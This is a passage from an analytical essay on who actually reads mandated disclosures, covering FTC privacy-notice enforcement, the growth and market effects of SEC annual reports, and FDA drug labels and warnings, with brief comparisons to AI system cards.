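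Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argue that the FTC's privacy cases made it the most influential privacy regulator in the United States. Almost all of these cases ended in settlements, so courts produced very few rulings. A settlement may forbid the practice, require a payment, or make the company delete data or submit to independent assessments. Lawyers who advise companies on privacy study each settlement closely and adjust their advice, so one case can influence firms that the agency has never investigated.

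Facebook's dealings with the FTC show how a privacy promise can lead to a penalty. Facebook told users they could limit some information to their friends, but apps those friends used could still obtain it. The FTC charged Facebook with deceiving users, and a settlement completed in 2012 barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices but imposed no fine. The FTC later accused Facebook of breaking the settlement, partly by again misleading users about what friends' apps could collect. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, accept changes to its oversight, and certify its compliance.

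In the opinion piece *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* (2019), Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove note that many people praised at least parts of the settlement, while others thought it trivial compared with Facebook's profits. Two FTC commissioners dissented. The case also took years, and the fine came only after a second round of accusations.

The FTC has sometimes held a company to a privacy promise that other companies made. Cartmanager supplied shopping-cart software to online shops that had promised not to sell their customers' data, and it secretly rented out the customer lists. It had no privacy notice of its own, so it had not broken any promise it had made. According to McDonald and Cranor, the FTC called the practice unfair because it violated the shops' notices. Cartmanager settled in 2005.

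Critics of the FTC say that it only checks whether a website keeps its own promises and sets no general standard of fairness. Under that approach, a company can avoid enforcement by promising very little. Solove and Hartzog reply that the agency has gone further, for instance by acting against careless data security and against firms that changed their terms retroactively. They are probably right about the agency, but their reply weakens the case for privacy notices, because if the FTC can punish a harmful practice whatever the company has published, the notice deserves less credit for protecting consumers.

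### How researchers checked them

A published notice also gives researchers something to test. Wagner cites a study that used software to compare the data mobile apps sent out with the apps' privacy policies, and found that 40% of the apps behaved inconsistently with their policies. Another group searched the policies for contradictions and found misleading statements in 14%. Readers would have struggled to detect either problem, and they cannot tell from a policy alone what an app sends.

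Outside checking was less useful when companies paid for it or the standard was low. TRUSTe, a private certification scheme, gave websites a privacy seal if they followed basic standards and documented their practices. One study that McDonald and Cranor cite found that sites with the seal typically offered less protection than sites without it. A customer who relied on the seal instead of reading the notice could easily have chosen a less protective site.

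*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) tracks the length, readability and vagueness of AI companies' privacy policies over time, much as Wagner did for websites.

It is harder to tell whether this reading and checking improved companies' conduct. Wagner concludes that recent laws have not substantially improved privacy online and have mainly produced bloated notices that describe more invasive practices. But the study measured the text of notices rather than companies' conduct, and the longer lists may partly reflect more candor about existing practices.

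### Which of the five conditions held

For consumers, almost none of the conditions held. They had a decision to make, but few were willing to spend the time needed to read the notices properly. Their main option was to give up the service, which is a poor one when, as McDonald and Cranor say of Wikipedia, there is no direct substitute. The notices were hard to compare because each company wrote its own in ordinary prose, and standard tables that helped readers in tests never caught on. The FTC did some checking on consumers' behalf, but consumers' own choices put little pressure on companies because so few people knew what they were agreeing to.

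The FTC was in a much better position. Its lawyers could understand a notice and had to decide whether to bring a case. It mattered less to them whether notices were easy to compare across companies, because they could check each notice against the company's own conduct. They could also impose consequences, and other companies' lawyers paid attention. This gave firms a reason to avoid false promises, though not necessarily to collect less data.

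Researchers were also competent readers, and they used software to compare thousands of notices, more than any person would have time to read. A researcher who catches an app breaking its own policy can publish the result, but only a regulator or a court can impose a penalty.

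## Who uses securities prospectuses and annual reports?

Professional investors are the main users of prospectuses and annual reports. Few people open a company's annual report when it comes out, but some of its readers manage large sums, and their trades move the share price. Other investors then trade at a price that reflects much of what the report contains. Securities filings are therefore the best evidence that a long document can be useful even if few people read it, although even professionals seem to overlook important changes in the text.

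### What companies must file

American law has required a prospectus for most public offerings of shares or bonds since 1933. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, also requires public companies to file an annual report, usually called a 10-K after its form number. The 10-K serves people who already own the shares or may buy them from another investor. Companies also file a shorter update, Form 10-Q, after each of the year's first three quarters.

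A 10-K contains accounts and a great deal of prose. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) reports that in 2013, descriptions of the business and its property made up 35% of the text, the financial statements and their notes 30%, and management's discussion of the results 25%. Much of this material also reaches buyers of new securities, because an established company can often use a short prospectus that refers them to its latest 10-K. Researchers are particularly interested in 10-Ks because companies file them every year under the same headings.

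SEC chairman Paul Atkins says in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* that disclosures should contain what a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding how to invest or vote, which lawyers call material information. The reasonable investor is a legal standard, and real investors may read much less than this hypothetical one.

### Who sets the rules and checks the text

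Companies have far less freedom in writing a 10-K than a privacy notice. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body whose standards the SEC recognizes, decides how companies must calculate and explain their figures. The SEC's Regulation S-K governs most of the rest, from the description of the business to executive pay.

An independent auditor checks the financial statements. At larger companies the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. The auditor reads the narrative sections only for conflicts with the accounts, and nobody outside the company certifies that its list of risks is complete.

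A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its annual report. SEC staff review every public company's filings at least once every three years and can send written questions that lead the company to revise its text. Investors can sue over misleading statements, and the SEC can also bring cases. These checks give readers good reason to trust a revenue figure, but less reason to trust a description of how strong the competition is.

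### How annual reports doubled in length

Dyer and colleagues analyzed 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013. Over that period, the median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. At 250 words a minute, 50,000 words take three hours and 20 minutes to read, much longer than the average system card takes.

The reports also became more repetitive. In 1996 the median report had 800 words in sentences repeated verbatim elsewhere in the document, and by 2013 it had almost 3,300. Boilerplate, standard wording with little information about the particular company, tripled. Dyer and colleagues counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common in other companies' reports that year. Across the period, such sentences made up 29% of the median report. About two-thirds of the text was in sentences that reused a phrase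 of at least eight words from the company's previous report.

Meanwhile, the prose contained fewer names, places and figures for its length. It also got harder to read, except for a short improvement around 1998, when the SEC introduced plain-English rules.

To find out what caused the growth, the researchers used software that groups words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. It might find, for example, that a report is 1.5% about pensions. The software sorted the text of the reports into 150 topics, which the researchers named. To check the topics, they showed assistants sets of six words, five from one topic and one from outside it, and asked them to find the word that didn't belong. The assistants picked the right word more often with 150 topics than with 200 or 250.

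Three topics grew much more than any other. All three were responses to new rules.

| Topic | Growth in median length, 1996–97 to 2012–13 (words) | Main rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair value (what an asset would sell for today) and write-downs | 4,317 | FASB standard SFAS 157 |
| Internal controls | 2,216 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 |
| Risk factors | 2,093 | SEC requirement of 2005 |
| Customer accounts, the next largest | 590 | no single rule |

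Each of the three topics grew sharply in the year its rule took effect. Dyer and colleagues conclude that these topics account for virtually all of the increase in length, which is probably too strong. The three gains in the table add up to about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by some 26,000. Medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the whole, but the gap is large enough that other causes may have contributed. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also advises caution about any single finding from such a broad study.

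The evidence against the obvious alternative explanations is stronger. Larger, more complex and loss-making companies do write longer reports, but the upward trend remained when the researchers allowed for these differences and when they followed the same companies throughout. No other topic shrank enough to offset the new material.

Companies wrote more even when a new rule had little to do with their business. Those with less to report on risks or internal controls often used boilerplate. As with privacy notices, lawyers may have thought it safer to add uninformative text than to leave something out.

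Some of the growth in annual reports may have been deliberate. *The information content of 10‐K file size change* (2020) reports that its findings on file size and later share returns are broadly consistent with managers using length to obscure bad news. Both explanations could be true, because rules that add pages of standard wording also give managers more places to hide bad news.

### How often people open them

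The SEC publishes company filings on its EDGAR website, and the server records each request for a document. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) used these records from 2003 to 2012 to count how often investors requested annual reports, which are filed on Form 10-K. The average publicly traded company had its 10-K requested only 28.4 times over the filing day and the next day. The median for the filing day alone was nine, according to a passage from the study quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who reads financial reports* (2018).

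Surprisingly, companies without publicly traded shares received almost as many requests as companies with them.

But the records leave out many readers. Li and Sun point out in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns* that investors can also get the information from company websites, Yahoo Finance or Bloomberg, whose terminals many professionals use all day. An analyst who downloads a report may also share it with a whole team.

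Loughran and McDonald also had to separate downloads by people from downloads by software. In an updated version of their data, the University of Notre Dame treats an internet address as a robot if it downloads 50 or more documents in a day. This rule is sensible, but it could exclude an office of analysts who share an address. Some of the robots probably downloaded documents for investors too. *How much is too much, how little is too little?*, an article about the study, says that robot downloads rose steeply after 2008 while requests from people stayed flat, and suggests that trading firms ran many of these programs.

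The true number of readers is therefore higher than 28, perhaps much higher, but is probably still tiny compared with the number of shareholders, which can reach hundreds of thousands in a large company.

### Why a few readers may be enough

In *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (1984), the law professors Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman explain how information can affect a share price when only a minority of investors have it. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and a fund manager concludes from a note in the accounts that they are worth $40. The process then works roughly as follows:

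1. The fund sells its shares, and other professionals who have read the note do the same.
2. Their selling pushes the price down towards $40.
3. Investors who have not read the note see the price fall, suspect that somebody knows something, and adjust their own estimates.
4. A person who has never heard of the note buys the shares for about $40 instead of $50.

The person in the last step gets most of the benefit of the disclosure without reading it. That benefit depends on how much money the informed investors can trade with, not on how many of them there are.

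An informed minority can have much more influence in securities markets than in the market for software. A fund that dislikes what it reads in a company's annual report (10-K) can sell millions of shares, including borrowed ones, while a shopper who dislikes a software licence can only decline to buy one copy. The fund also profits if it is right, so it has a reason to pay people to read filings, but nobody pays shoppers to study licences.

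Gilson and Kraakman add that prices adjust more fully when information is easy to obtain, understand and verify. Mandatory filings make all three easier, at least in principle. Without them, every fund would have to investigate a company's debts separately, and outsiders could not see many of those debts. This is a strong counterexample to Ben-Shahar's claim that intermediaries do not need mandated disclosure.

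The mechanism has limits even in theory. Shares sold to the public for the first time have no market price yet, so buyers have to rely on the company, its bankers and the large investors who bid for the shares. A correct price also protects people only from paying too much, and a retired person can pay the correct price for a share that is too risky for them.

### The companies that had to start disclosing in 1964

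The best-known test of whether investors benefit from these rules uses a 1964 change in American law. Before then, companies on a stock exchange had to report regularly, but most companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers, did not. Congress extended the requirement to the larger over-the-counter companies.

*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), by Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, compares the over-the-counter companies with listed ones, which already had to report and so had little to gain from the law. After adjustment for differences such as company size, shares in the most affected companies returned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than shares in the listed companies between the first proposal of the law and the date it took effect. The affected shares gained about another 3.5% in the weeks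 around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

Shareholders received these large gains whether or not they read the reports. Much of the increase came before the new duty applied, apparently because investors anticipated its effects. The three economists suggest that disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' interests. If so, the law worked partly by changing how disclosers behaved, as drinking-water reports seem to have done.

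The study cannot isolate the effect of the documents, because the same law also extended rules on shareholder votes and on trading by company insiders. The economists also could not determine how much of the shareholders' gain came at the expense of others, such as managers who lost perks. The study compared companies that had to report with companies that did not, so it does not show whether a 50,000-word report is better than a 23,000-word one.

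### What the market missed

Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, found that share prices generally do not respond to changes in the wording of a 10-K as soon as the company files it. This suggests that professional readers miss some important news at first.

One of their examples is Baxter International, a maker of medical products. In its February 2010 annual report, Baxter warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" connected with its Colleague infusion pump, which delivers fluids and drugs to patients. The previous year's report had mentioned only "additional charges". Baxter also used the word "recall" 50% more often and named the pump almost three times as often. The share price did not react to the filing. Two months later, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps. In early May it reported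 that Baxter had to recall the Colleague. The shares lost more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

To see whether this was a general pattern, Cohen and colleagues collected the annual and quarterly reports of US public companies from 1995 to 2014 and compared each with the same company's report from a year earlier. One of their four measures of similarity, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. For instance, "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six words, for a score of 0.83. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect weakness in sales" share two of eight, for a score of 0.25.

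Each month, the researchers ranked companies by their scores and divided them into five equal groups. They calculated the return from buying shares in the group that had changed its reports least and betting against the group that had changed them most. They included a company only from the month after its report came out, so that any investor could have made the same trades.

This strategy earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, or up to 7% a year, beyond what standard measures of risk would predict. The gains continued for as long as 18 months and did not reverse, which suggests that the changed wording contained real news and investors had not just panicked. Changes also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies. Returns were highest for changes to the risk-factor section, at 1.88% a month. The paper's abstract includes this figure, but it is less precise than the main result.

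Cohen and colleagues classified 86% of the changes as negative in tone. This may be because shareholders are more likely to sue a company for omitting bad news than for omitting good news. The positive changes predicted higher returns.

The researchers also used the SEC's download records to test whether inattention was the cause. When many of the investors who downloaded a new report also downloaded the previous year's, presumably to compare them, the share price reacted more at filing and the changes predicted less of the later return. Investors also handled changes better when the text itself compared the years, with phrases such as "compared to last year". Companies normally print earlier years' figures beside the new ones in financial tables, but they do not do this for prose.

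Length may be part of the problem too. Dyer and colleagues review research that links longer and less readable filings to slower price adjustment and less trading by small investors. But Cohen and colleagues found that their result remained after they controlled for report length, so length cannot fully explain it.

*Lazy Prices* weakens the argument that a few readers are enough, but does not refute it. The information did eventually reach the share price, often through news stories or the next set of results. Some delay is to be expected, because if prices reflected everything at once, nobody could earn money by reading filings, and professionals would stop reading them. But many months is a long delay for a comparison that a word processor can make in seconds, and anyone who bought Baxter shares in March 2010 paid too much. The data end in 2014, and investors who learned of the strategy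 may since have reduced the profit by trading on it.

### Attempts to shorten the filings

Regulators have complained about the length of filings for years. *SEC Soliciting Comments On Potential Deregulation Of Public Company Disclosures* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2015 survey about proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote. Investors thought 25 pages was ideal, but the average among some 3,000 large and medium-sized companies was 80. In 2020 the SEC amended Regulation S-K to discourage repetition and immaterial detail. One change requires companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a summary of up to two pages, which makes the report easier to use but slightly longer.

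The SEC began a broader effort in 2025 with a public discussion of the rules on executive pay. In January 2026 Atkins ordered a review of the whole of Regulation S-K, which he said had grown from the size of a gym locker to that of an AI data center. He borrowed a warning from a 1976 Supreme Court opinion about burying shareholders in "an avalanche" of immaterial information. Several proposals followed:

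- On 5 May the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. The new form would require the same kinds of information as the old one, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), so investors would get fewer documents but not simpler ones.
- On 19 May it proposed lighter duties for smaller companies. About 81% of the companies that now report would qualify, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026).
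- In September it proposed abolishing the "glossy" annual report, as Beyoud (2026), in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*, describes. This is the version that companies send to shareholders in addition to filing a 10-K.
- On 13 November the SEC (2026) proposed shorter disclosures on executive pay. Most companies would have to cover two executives instead of five or more, and three new tables would replace the four main ones.

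The last proposal is set out in a 542-page document. The SEC estimates that it would save each company an average of $244,000 a year, according to Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026).

The half-yearly option has met the most resistance, and the objectors are a good indication of who uses the filings. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that groups representing investment advisers, financial planners and analysts warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients. Accounting professors at the Wharton School argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. Persson (2026) raises the concern in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before;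 here's why it went back* that reports will become less standardized if companies can choose their own schedule.

The main proposals were still awaiting adoption in mid-November, according to Mintz's *SEC Proposes Executive And Director Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026). Even if the SEC adopts them all, the 10-K may not get much shorter. Companies usually put the details of executive pay in the proxy statement, and none of the proposals deals directly with fair value, internal controls or risk factors, the three topics that grew most in Dyer and colleagues' study. Fair value disclosures come mainly from accounting standards, and internal control disclosures from an act of Congress. The SEC controls the rules on risk factors, but Atkins has left those for a final stage that his staff are still working on.

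### The five conditions in the stock market

Securities filings meet the conditions better than privacy notices do. Analysts and fund managers are competent readers, and they must decide whether to buy, hold or sell. They can act within minutes, and large shareholders can vote against the directors. The accounts are comparable because companies follow the same standards and print earlier years' figures alongside the new ones. The prose is much harder to compare, and *Lazy Prices* suggests that investors lose money as a result. Auditors and the SEC provide outside checks, mostly on the figures, and companies face penalties for misleading investors.

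Disclosure also affects the company through its share price. A lower price makes raising money more expensive, reduces the value of managers' own shares and may attract a takeover bid. The 1964 study suggests that managers respond to this pressure in ways that shareholders value. But the pressure comes from people who want a good return, so it works best for facts that affect profits.

An investor who ignores a 10-K still buys shares at a price that reflects its contents, because professional readers have helped to set that price. An AI subscription costs the same whether the system card reports a serious fault or none, so people who don't read the card can't judge the model's safety from the fee. If the developer's shares trade publicly, bad news in a card could lower the share price, but only as far as investors expect it to hurt profits. A danger that falls mainly on third parties might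 barely affect the share price, and a person choosing a chatbot would be unlikely to check it.

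## Who reads drug labels, and what do they change?

Manufacturers write the full label on a prescription medicine for doctors and pharmacists. Its warnings do change what doctors prescribe, but often slowly, and they sometimes lead doctors to avoid a drug when the aim was only to make them more careful. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees the evidence behind the label and must approve the wording before anyone can sell the drug, a regulatory check that privacy notices and the prose in annual reports lack.

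### The documents that count as labels

The term "drug label" covers several documents with different readers. The longest is the prescribing information, a technical text for professionals. It may open with a boxed warning, a short, black-bordered passage about the drug's most serious risks. *Different Black Box Warning Labeling for Same-Class Drugs* (Panagiotou, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2011) calls this the strongest safety warning a label can carry.

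Patients get other documents. With certain drugs, the pharmacist gives them a Medication Guide, a leaflet in plainer language. According to a pharmacy law textbook on Skyscape, a 1996 law took away the FDA's authority to set up a comprehensive patient-information program for all drugs. Two years later, the agency used its remaining authority to require Medication Guides for drugs that pose a "serious and significant concern". With most other drugs, patients get a leaflet that a private publisher writes and the FDA does not review. The textbook says some of these leaflets are crowded, repetitive and extremely long, and lack clear steps for a patient who has a bad reaction.

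| Document | Main reader | Writer | Does the FDA approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing information | Doctors and pharmacists | Manufacturer | Yes |
| Boxed warning | Doctors and pharmacists | Manufacturer, often because the FDA requires it | Yes |
| Medication Guide | Patients taking certain drugs with serious risks | Manufacturer | Yes |
| Pharmacy leaflet | Patients | Private publisher | No |

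The learned intermediary doctrine in American law reflects patients' reliance on their doctors to read the prescribing information.

### How the FDA reviews a label

When a manufacturer applies to sell a drug, it submits draft prescribing information and its clinical trial results. FDA staff check the draft against the results. They can examine individual patients' data and repeat the company's calculations, so they do not have to trust its summary. The two sides then negotiate the wording, and the FDA approves the label as part of the application. Any other labeling counts as promotional, as Pollard, Mikson and colleagues (2026) explain in *FDA Issues Final Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*.

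If the FDA is not satisfied, it sends the company a complete response letter, which keeps the drug off the market until the company fixes the problem. *This Week at FDA* (Craven, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the FDA rejected a cancer drug from ITM Isotope Technologies because of manufacturing issues, although it had no clinical or safety concerns.

The FDA used to publish these letters only for drugs that it later approved. Since July 2025 it has published them in real time, including for drugs still awaiting approval (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). At least one lawyer argues that this violates the agency's regulations, and the FDA has announced a new rule to make its authority clear. If the practice continues, outsiders will be able to read the regulator's objections to a drug as well as the company's account of it.

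Drug trials are often too small or too short to reveal rare side effects, so some harms are discovered only after a drug has been approved and many thousands of patients have taken it. The FDA can then require a change to the label. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a study of drugs for anemia in cancer patients, reports that since 2007 the FDA has also required some manufacturers to take further safety measures, which can include obtaining patients' consent to the risks.

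FDA staff review a drug's warnings together with its trial results, which is a much more thorough check than the list of risks in an annual report receives.

### Up to 525 side effects on one label

FDA approval has not kept drug labels short. *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload*, in Psychiatric News, describes a 2011 study in which Jon Duke of the Indiana University School of Medicine and colleagues counted the side effects on 5,602 labels. They collected every drug label that was on DailyMed, a federal website, on one day in December 2009. They then used software to identify the side effects, which it had done with 94% accuracy in an earlier test.

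The median label listed 49 different side effects. The average was almost 70, because a minority of labels listed far more. About one label in ten had over 150, 84 labels had over 300, and the longest list had 525. The software found 534,125 entries, or about 95 per label, so labels evidently list some side effects more than once.

The lists of side effects were longest for drugs used in psychiatry, neurology and rheumatology. Newer drugs had longer lists than older ones. The 200 most commonly dispensed drugs also had longer lists than the rest, probably in part because a drug with more users generates more reports of problems. The labels doctors have the most reason to consult are therefore among the hardest to use.

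Serious risks can be hard to find in a long list because most of the entries do not call for any action. Suppose a label puts 70 side effects, including headache and liver failure, in a single list, and five are dangerous enough to change a doctor's decision. The doctor has to pick out those five. Headache is probably on the labels of competing drugs too, so it does not help the doctor choose between them. A patient who takes four such drugs has up to 280 entries to consider, and if the patient feels dizzy, all four labels may list dizziness.

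Some entries may not be side effects. People get headaches whether or not they take a drug, and a manufacturer may list headaches anyway because a warning offers legal protection. Duke told Psychiatric News that he wanted the FDA to keep reassessing the evidence for entries without a clear causal link, and to define which effects are too minor to include. Two pharmacists who commented on his study, Christine Cheng and Joseph Guglielmo, called for labels to rank side effects by priority, according to the UCSF School of Pharmacy.

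The prescribing information already ranks risks to some extent. Wu, Ingle and colleagues (2019) explain in *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* that the most severe reactions belong in the boxed warning, the next most severe under "warnings and precautions", and the rest under "adverse reactions". They searched the labels of 1,164 drugs for terms from a standard medical dictionary. Of the 3,819 distinct terms they found, about 12% appeared in at least one boxed warning, 53% under warnings and precautions, and 77.5% under adverse reactions. The boxed warning is evidently much more selective than the section below it.

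The ranking is also less useful for comparing drugs. Panagiotou and colleagues point out that similar drugs may have different boxed warnings or receive the same warning at different times. A doctor could therefore be wrong to assume that a drug without a boxed warning is safer than a similar drug with one.

### The half page at the front

In 2006 the FDA changed the format of the prescribing information to make it easier to use. New labels must begin with Highlights, a summary limited to about half a page, followed by a table of contents and the full text. The Highlights summarize any boxed warning and cover the drug's uses, doses, main warnings and most common side effects, with the number of the full section beside each item.

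The Highlights must also list recent major changes to the label, so a doctor who already knows the drug can see what is new without comparing two versions. Annual reports have no such list for changes to their prose, so investors have missed changes like the one in Baxter's warning about its infusion pump.

The FDA also tried to shorten the full text with guidelines that discouraged "exhaustive lists of every reported adverse event, no matter how infrequent or minor". But Duke and colleagues concluded that the guidelines did not appear to have reduced what they called overwarning.

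Their evidence is not decisive. They collected the labels less than four years after the reform, and many older drugs did not have to adopt the new format. A count of side effects also cannot show whether the Highlights helped doctors find the serious ones. Still, adding a summary was the simpler half of the reform, because shortening the list of side effects means deleting entries one by one and, as with annual reports, omitting an entry can seem riskier than including it.

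### How doctors respond to warnings

A doctor who learns of a new risk can immediately choose another drug, so if a warning works, prescription records should show a change. Most research relies on these records, which show what doctors prescribed but not whether they had read the label, because a doctor may also hear about a risk from a colleague, a letter or the news.

Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey (2012) reviewed the American research from 1990 to 2010. According to a slide presentation by Dusetzina (2011), their search found 1,432 articles. They read 110 in full and kept 49. O'Reilly (2012) reports that these 49 covered 16 medicines and dealt with public advisories and letters to doctors as well as new label warnings.

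Some warnings had immediate, strong effects, but many had delayed effects or none. Warnings about a specific drug led to particularly large falls in its use, although the number of patients who switched to a similar drug varied. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* summarizes the review as finding that public advisories reduced use of the drug and led to a "fleeting" increase in monitoring. Doctors seem to find it easier to stop prescribing a drug than to keep prescribing it with more care, perhaps because monitoring takes extra appointments and tests.

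Warnings also affected patients they were not meant for. AHRQ's *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary by the US health research agency that helped fund the review, describes a large fall in use among patients at risk and a modest fall among the others.

Even these mixed results may be too favorable. *Impact of safety-related regulatory action on clinical practice* (Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues, 2012) found that simple before-and-after studies made warnings look more effective than better-designed studies did. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a warning about a bladder drug, explains that the simple studies ignore existing trends. Suppose monthly prescriptions for a drug fall steadily from 100 to 90 in the year before a warning and from 90 to 80 in the year after. The average drops from 95 to 85, so a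 before-and-after study would attribute a fall of ten to the warning. An interrupted time series, which compares prescriptions after the warning with a projection of the earlier trend, would find no effect.

The wording of a warning may matter too. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compares two warnings in Scotland, from 2004 and 2009, about giving antipsychotic drugs to older people with dementia. It finds much stronger evidence that the 2004 warning reduced prescribing than that the 2009 one did. The warnings differed markedly in design and in how regulators distributed them. The result fits American research in which warnings had more effect when they clearly specified what doctors should do. But the study compares only two warnings, and doctors may have had less room to reduce prescribing by 2009.

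A drug warning can have a large effect and still do harm. The FDA warned that varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, might cause psychiatric problems. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* safety messages, a study of the health system for American veterans, links the warnings to a fall in prescriptions that may have harmed public health. It also reports that use fell 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and cites company figures showing that sales fell by about a third between 2008 and 2014. The study could not separate the effect of the FDA's warnings from that of the veterans' health system's own messages and guidance. In 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning, after a large trial had found no significant increase in serious psychiatric side effects.

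### The warnings about antidepressants

Researchers have studied antidepressant warnings more often than any other drug warnings. In October 2003 the FDA warned that people under 18 might become suicidal soon after starting an antidepressant. It required a boxed warning on all antidepressants in January 2005 and extended the warning to adults up to age 24 in May 2007. That version was still in force in late 2024, when The Hospitalist reported on the dispute over the warning.

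With its antidepressant warnings, the FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely for suicidal thoughts, but it did not ask them to stop treating depression. In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) identified 34 studies of what happened afterwards, 11 of which met their standards for research design.

Doctor visits for depression fell by 20% to 40% after the warnings, and antidepressant use fell by 20% to 50%, according to The Hospitalist's account of the review. Suicides rose abruptly, as did poisonings with psychotropic drugs. The results suggest that the warnings frightened doctors and families, fewer young people received treatment, and some were harmed as a result. Soumerai concluded that the warnings may now do more harm than good, and some doctors and researchers want the FDA to revise or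 remove them.

The FDA wanted doctors to monitor patients more closely, but there is hardly any evidence on whether they did. The reviewers found only one study of this and urged caution about drawing conclusions from it, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

The evidence is stronger for the fall in treatment than for the rise in suicides. A doctor worried by a warning can decide not to prescribe, and other FDA warnings have had the same effect. Suicide rates depend on many other things, which may also have changed in those years. The warnings applied to the whole country at once, so researchers could not compare young Americans who were subject to them with similar ones who were not. Poisonings are an imperfect measure of suicide attempts, since some are accidents and many attempts involve other methods. The warnings also received heavy news coverage, so parents may have reacted to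 a headline without ever seeing the label. Piening and colleagues name media coverage as a factor that such studies need to take into account.

The FDA's original concern came from clinical trials, in which chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo, so a difference between the two groups is hard to attribute to anything but the drug. A later rise in suicides across the country would not refute that finding, because an antidepressant could make some young patients suicidal in the first weeks even if leaving too many others untreated does greater harm overall.

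The review supports rewording the warning more than removing it. Removal would deprive doctors of information about a risk that the trials found. A warning with instructions to schedule an early follow-up visit and an equally plain statement of the danger of untreated depression might deter fewer doctors from treating patients, but this is a plausible guess that nobody has tested.

### A single page for patients

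A patient has fewer options than a doctor, who can write a different prescription. But patients decide every day whether to take a pill, what to combine it with and when a symptom is bad enough to call for help. A short leaflet about those decisions could help someone who would get nothing from a list of 70 side effects.

The FDA has tried for decades to give every patient such a document. Citeline's *US Patient Medical Information Rule* recounts that the agency proposed mandatory patient labeling in 1980, only for the incoming Reagan administration to withdraw it. The current plan, FDA's *Medication Guides* (2023), would require a one-page document called Patient Medication Information for prescription drugs that people take at home. FDA's *Patient Medication Information (PMI)* sets out the main features:

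- Manufacturers would write the page in a standard format, and the FDA would approve it.
- The page would replace Medication Guides, but doctors would keep the full prescribing information.
- Pharmacists would hand it over on paper unless the patient asked for an electronic copy.
- Generic drugs would generally have to use the same page as the original brand.

Researchers developed the format by comparing how well patients understood and remembered different prototypes and existing Medication Guides. This is a better basis for a design than a lawyer's judgement about completeness, but it does not show that people would read the page at home, where nobody is testing them and the page may come with other leaflets. Researchers have also tested a drug facts box, an even more compact format that puts benefits and harms in a table.

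The one-page document is not yet law, but it is closer than it was a year ago. Public comments closed in November 2023. In September 2025 the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, still listed the plan among the FDA's long-term actions. According to Craven, the health department moved it to the final-rule stage in August 2026. *RA/QA News Roll*, from the consultancy The FDA Group (2026), lists it among the rules to expect. Important rules normally go to the White House for review before publication, but this one was not among the 173 in the White House's *Executive Order Review Search Results* in late October. Eglovitch warns that agencies often miss their planned dates, sometimes by several years. The FDA also proposes to phase in the page over five years once the rule is final.

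Meanwhile, the FDA intends to propose that drug commercials on television and radio include every side effect on the approved label. Companies can now state the major risks and refer people elsewhere for the rest. For a drug with 49 side effects, the median in Duke and colleagues' study, reading out one a second would take most of a one-minute commercial. The FDA's reason is that companies have used the current rule to conceal serious risks, which may well be true. But a viewer who hears 49 side effects in a row is unlikely to remember the one that matters.

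### Why labels meet the conditions better for doctors

Doctors can understand drug labels and act on them when they write a prescription, by choosing another drug, a lower dose or closer monitoring. Standard sections make labels easier to compare than privacy notices, although similar drugs can have different warnings. Warnings can also reduce a manufacturer's sales by turning doctors away from a drug, as appears to have happened with varenicline. The prescribing information doesn't work for most patients, because few of them have the training to use it.

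The greatest strength of drug labels is that an outside body checks them. The FDA sees the data, can demand different wording and can refuse to let the company sell the drug. This protects patients before any doctor opens the label, and would do so even if most doctors never read past the Highlights. The protection comes from the FDA's power over the product, and a law that only required manufacturers to publish a label would not provide that power.

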